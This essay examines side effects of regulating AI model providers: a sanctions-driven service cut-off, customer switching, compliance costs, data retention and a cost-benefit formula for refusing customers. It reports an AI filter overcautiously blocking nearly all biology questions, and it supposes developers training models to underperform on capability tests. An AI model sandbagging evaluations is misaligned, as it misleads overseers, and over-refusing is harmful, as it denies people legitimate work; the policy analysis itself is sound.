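In July 2025, the European Union put sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's service on 22 July. Employees lost their email and Teams accounts, and Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off.

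Microsoft restored the service by 30 July, while the sanctions were still in force and before the court had ruled on the dispute. Microsoft had said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, so it may have received assurances or found a lawful way to continue. It may also have initially suspended more than the sanctions required. Without seeing Microsoft's legal advice, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was over-compliance or a cautious reading of an unclear rule.

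Either way, Nayara lost its service before anyone outside Microsoft had examined the question. Ending new services but giving the company a few weeks to retrieve its data would have done less damage, and access to old emails probably would not have helped Russia sell oil.

### Do customers move to Chinese models?

Many critics of the June order predicted that customers would leave American providers. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, said that European and Asian customers were already looking elsewhere and that China was the only real alternative, but he gave no usage data. William Reinsch, a former export-control official, makes the same argument from history in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives.

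*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an early independent study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of the order to 17.6 per cent two weeks later. Over the same period, the share of the Chinese developer Z.ai rose from nothing to 6.7 per cent.

These changes in market share are weak evidence that the order drove customers away. Z.ai released its much cheaper GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and would probably have gained customers without it. The study's daily figures imply that Z.ai's starting share was a little under 2 per cent, not zero. The launch of Fable 5 had also temporarily raised Anthropic's share from 19.1 per cent. Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June to 5.6 trillion in the last, because the whole market grew.

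The move to open-weight models had also begun earlier. Tunguz, a venture capital investor, found that they already accounted for 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter traffic he could classify.

Business spending suggests a slower change. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending. Among businesses that paid for AI, the share using platforms that host open models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. But Anthropic's share also rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, the month after the order, to 43.5 per cent. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, but gave cost and performance as its reasons.

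Ramp's figures cover American businesses, which had less reason than foreign ones to fear another export order. A survey asking European and Asian customers why they switched would be a better test. It is plausible that regulation causes customers to switch providers, but this effect has not yet been measured, and price explains much of the switching observed so far.

### Compliance costs and large providers

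Some compliance costs are nearly the same for companies of any size. If a customer-checking programme costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05 per cent of revenue at a provider with $10 billion in sales and 10 per cent at one with $50 million. The smaller provider has to raise its prices, leave the market or sell through a larger company.

Regulation can create extra work for providers. In response to the June order, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to important new models, assign staff to help test them, supply computing power for government research and monitor reports of bypasses around the clock. It had already doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch. Customers may face extra work too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider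 whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

The AI newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules and few models get through. Markets with high fixed costs can become very concentrated, as banking shows. Borchert and colleagues cite research that found the five largest American banks hold 92 per cent of the country's trade-finance claims. They attribute this to the cost of building and maintaining relationships between banks, but do not say how much of that cost comes from regulation.

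For AI, the harm to smaller providers is still mostly a prediction. The June order applied to one of the largest developers, and its smaller rivals could keep selling. The November rule on rented chips does not cover customers with little computing power. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model also inherits many of the developer's safeguards. A rule that applied the same staffing and testing duties to every developer would be much harder on small ones, but a threshold based on a model's capabilities could avoid that.

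### Data retention and privacy

A provider has to keep customers' requests to catch misuse that becomes visible only over many of them. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and said this carried "real costs for us with customers". A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no supplier would store their documents. The stored requests are also a target for thieves, and the authorities can demand them.

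Anthropic adopted this policy before the June order, as part of its own defences. The policy therefore shows that monitoring can reduce privacy, but not that regulation caused the loss. A legal duty to detect misuse could lead every provider to retain data in this way, and customers could then no longer choose one that deletes their data at once.

Nationality rules would require another kind of data. To keep serving Americans under an order like June's, a provider would have to collect proof of citizenship or residence from every user, including the many who make only harmless requests. An outside verifier could reduce the risk by checking the document, telling the provider only whether the person qualified, and then deleting the copy.

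The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that controls on AI models can also restrict expression, because people need these tools to communicate and share knowledge. In the 1990s, EFF fought export controls on encryption software and helped to establish that the US Constitution protects code as speech. Courts would still have to decide how far a precedent about publishing code applies to a rented service, and EFF accepts that AI models raise new questions. The concern is a practical one for people who can't safely identify themselves, such as dissidents, who would lose access under a strict identity rule.

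### Delayed, blocked and hidden capabilities

In June, Axios reported fears that developers would remove abilities that defenders use, because finding a flaw and finding a target can look the same. Stamos thought the order had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models. An unnamed legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might also stop cooperating with government testers if a bad result could lead to a shutdown.

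Some of these side effects occurred. OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 until July at the administration's request, and Anthropic's new filter made Fable 5 less useful for debugging. But developers kept doing security work. OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access, which both opened after the order, help approved customers write attack code. Anthropic also kept cooperating with the government, though it may not have felt free to refuse after losing two products for 18 days.

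Regulation could also lead developers to hide their models' abilities, which is hard to observe. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test whose result might trigger restrictions, then restore the ability later. There is no public evidence that an American developer has done this because of the 2026 rules.

Developers also limit and conceal capabilities for their own reasons. Two days before the order, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would make Fable 5's safeguards against frontier AI development visible to users. Anthropic had previously applied them without telling users, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

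Anthropic also blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. By August it had rewritten the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent in tests, while the filter still generally caught dangerous research. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but if the result is roughly right, most of the original blocks were unnecessary for safety, and Anthropic removed them by improving the filter without changing its aim.

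### The cost of leaving providers alone

Supporters of regulation can accept all these side effects and still argue that not regulating providers harms people too. The people GTG-1002 attacked were not Anthropic's customers in that transaction and could not negotiate over its safeguards. Reinsch worries about excessive controls, but he also criticises those who want to sell American technology everywhere, because some of it will inevitably reach China and Russia.

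The earlier formula can express this reply. Let s be the customer's own gain from the service, beyond the price, and H the harm to other people if the customer is one that the law ought to bar. Society gains from serving the customer if

r + s > qH, so q < (r + s) ÷ H.

Suppose the provider gains $2,000 from serving a customer (r), the customer gains $3,000 (s) and misuse does $300,000 of harm (H). Society should then accept a risk of misuse of up to 1.67 per cent, but the provider accepts only up to 0.67 per cent because it ignores the customer's gain. Refusing customers whose risk falls between those two figures is wasteful. Refusing a customer with a 3 per cent risk is right if no better check exists, even though 97 out of 100 such customers are innocent.

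If the likely harm is a $10 million attack on a hospital, the acceptable risk falls to 0.05 per cent. A provider facing a $300,000 penalty would then serve too many people. Counting the innocent customers refused is therefore not enough to show that a rule is too strict. Nobody has good estimates of the likely harm for AI models.

### Rules with fewer side effects

Better checks do the most to reduce the conflict between the two aims. A government could keep a register of verified organisations and a list of barred ones, both of which every provider could search cheaply. Combined with a safe harbour, these records would help the small customers that providers now have the least reason to investigate.

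Rules can also target a dangerous use instead of a nationality. The filter that Anthropic built after the June order blocked the reported technique and left the rest of the service running. A government could first order a fix like this, with a short deadline, and suspend the model if the fix failed. It would still need the power to suspend a model immediately when a serious attack is in progress.

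Officials and developers would need to agree on which bypasses count as serious. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. A bypass that exposed only what older models could already do would score low on the first measure. Developers should not set the scores alone, since they lose money when a model goes offline.

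When a cut-off is necessary, customers can often keep some access. Fable 5 already sends blocked requests to an older model, and the same arrangement could keep a hospital's automated work running during a suspension. Sanctions rules sometimes allow time to wind down contracts. A similar period for software would have let Nayara retrieve its data.

Regulators would also need to measure how often providers refuse lawful customers, which the banking rules largely failed to show. Each quarter, a provider could give an independent examiner a random sample of the customers it had refused. If the examiner cleared 95 out of 100, the regulator could estimate how many lawful customers the rule was excluding and decide whether to change the checks or the penalties.
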